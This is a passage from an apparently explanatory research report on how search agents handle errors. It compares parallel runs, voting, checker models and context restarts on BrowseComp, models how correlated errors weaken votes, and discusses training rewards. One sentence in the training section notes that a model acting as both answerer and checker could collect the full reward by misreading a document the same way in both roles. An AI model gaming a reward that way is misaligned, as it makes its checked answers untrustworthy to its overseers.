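| 24 more runs, then a vote | About 560 | 40.8% |
| A check of each answer, then a weighted vote | About 100 | 45% |

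The checker sees the candidate answer and searches for evidence about it. This could produce false support, but it can also reveal a wrong answer, because a BrowseComp question lists several conditions that the answer must meet. For example, a search for a video game's release year can show that the game does not fit. This is a positive test that can fail, unlike a search for "Josef Hale designed the Carrow Point lighthouse". The checker's advantage would probably be smaller for questions with only one condition.

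Whether several short runs beat one long run with the same total compute depends on the task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found that splitting the budget between runs helped most on medical and expert-knowledge questions that models answered without tools, and least on tasks such as software engineering, where later steps build on the state of the environment. They did not test search agents, whose work partly resembles both kinds of task.

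A system can also send several queries at once within a single run. A mistake in one query's results then can't affect the other queries in the batch, although a mistake the agent made earlier can appear in all of them. *CHART* (2026) compared two agents trained on the same data with the same reward, each making about 25 searches per question. The agent that sent several queries per turn was more accurate on a set of 150 questions. The agent that sent one query at a time processed 2.5 times as much input text, because it reread its growing context at every turn.

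### Discarding the context and restarting

A cheaper alternative to parallel runs is to delete the search history when it becomes too long and start again from the question. *AgentSwing* (2026) compared this with keeping the five latest steps and with writing a summary, allowing each method 400 turns. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were:

| Method | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | Humanity's Last Exam |
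|---|---|---|---|
| Discard everything | 58.0 | 70.2 | 42.0 |
| Keep the latest steps | 52.0 | 69.9 | 39.6 |
| Summarise | 48.5 | 69.2 | 43.5 |

Restarting had a large advantage on only one of the three tests. The BrowseComp result fits the idea that a summary can carry an early mistake forward, but the experiment did not measure this. The methods also may have used different numbers of turns, even though their limits were equal.

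Restarted agents often search much more. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), restarting raised accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions from 49.5% to 66.0%, but the average number of steps rose from 86 to 302. *Step 3.5 Flash* suggests that restarting helps because each restart works like a fresh attempt. Methods that took more steps also generally scored higher, so some of the gain may come from extra searching rather than from forgetting a mistake. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that restarting scored 67.6 on BrowseComp, comparable to parallel runs but with fewer steps.

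Deleting everything also discards useful evidence. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a combined method that keeps recent results during the search and restarts only if the context is still too long. This method did better than restarting alone at every compute budget tested. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026), restarting at a lower length limit reduced the number of inconclusive searches but used more tool calls and left more runs unfinished.

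The benefit also shrinks on harder questions. *LoHoSearch* (2026) combined restarts with a check that the answer met every condition in the question. This added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but only 6.8 on a harder benchmark, where the final score was 16.8%.

All of these systems restart when the context gets long, whether or not there are signs of an error. Self-confirming drift may produce a confident answer after two or three searches, well before the length limit, and that run would never restart. A system would need another trigger to catch it, such as a neutral search whose results contradict the answer.

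### Why separate runs can share an error

Separate runs don't share text, but they usually share a model, a retriever and a collection. If the model tends to confuse William IV with George III, many of its runs will make that mistake. If most documents name the wrong lighthouse designer, even different models may agree on the wrong answer.

An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence from a vote. Suppose each run is right 60% of the time and there is only one plausible wrong answer. If five independent runs all give the same answer, the odds that it is right are 0.6⁵ to 0.4⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

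Now suppose that on half of the questions the five runs are all right (60%) or all wrong (40%) together, while on the other half they remain independent. The chance of five matching right answers is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.339, and the chance of five matching wrong ones is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.205. The probability that the shared answer is right falls to 62%, barely better than the 60% for a single run.

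Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Song cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Errors were more alike among the larger and more accurate models. Changing the retriever or the wording of the first query might add variety with little extra effort, but it can't correct a misleading document collection.

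### Rewarding searches and evidence during training

The remedies above add work each time a user asks a question, while training moves much of that work to an earlier stage. Huang and colleagues' reward for queries that find new evidence seems to have improved the queries but not the model's use of the results, so it is better suited to fixing faulty queries than faulty updates.

Li and colleagues rewarded the use of evidence instead. During training, a response earned 0 if every claim matched the blind checker's answer and −1 if any claim differed. The checker received the same reward, and the method needed no reference answers. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sets of multi-hop questions with the documents supplied.

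| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Reward for the answering role only | 31.6% |
| Reward for both answering and checking | 37.8% |

The strict reward also worked better than a penalty proportional to the share of wrong claims. But the same model plays both roles, so it can get the full reward by misreading a document the same way in each. The documents were also fixed, so the model did not learn which queries to send.

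Neither result measures recovery from an early mistake. The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues, whose training helped a model recover from wrong drafts but made it worse at using correct ones. Their task involved no search. A direct test would run the same search agent before and after training, starting from the same wrong and correct partial outputs. Without the correct ones, an agent that had learned to abandon every early answer would appear to recover well.
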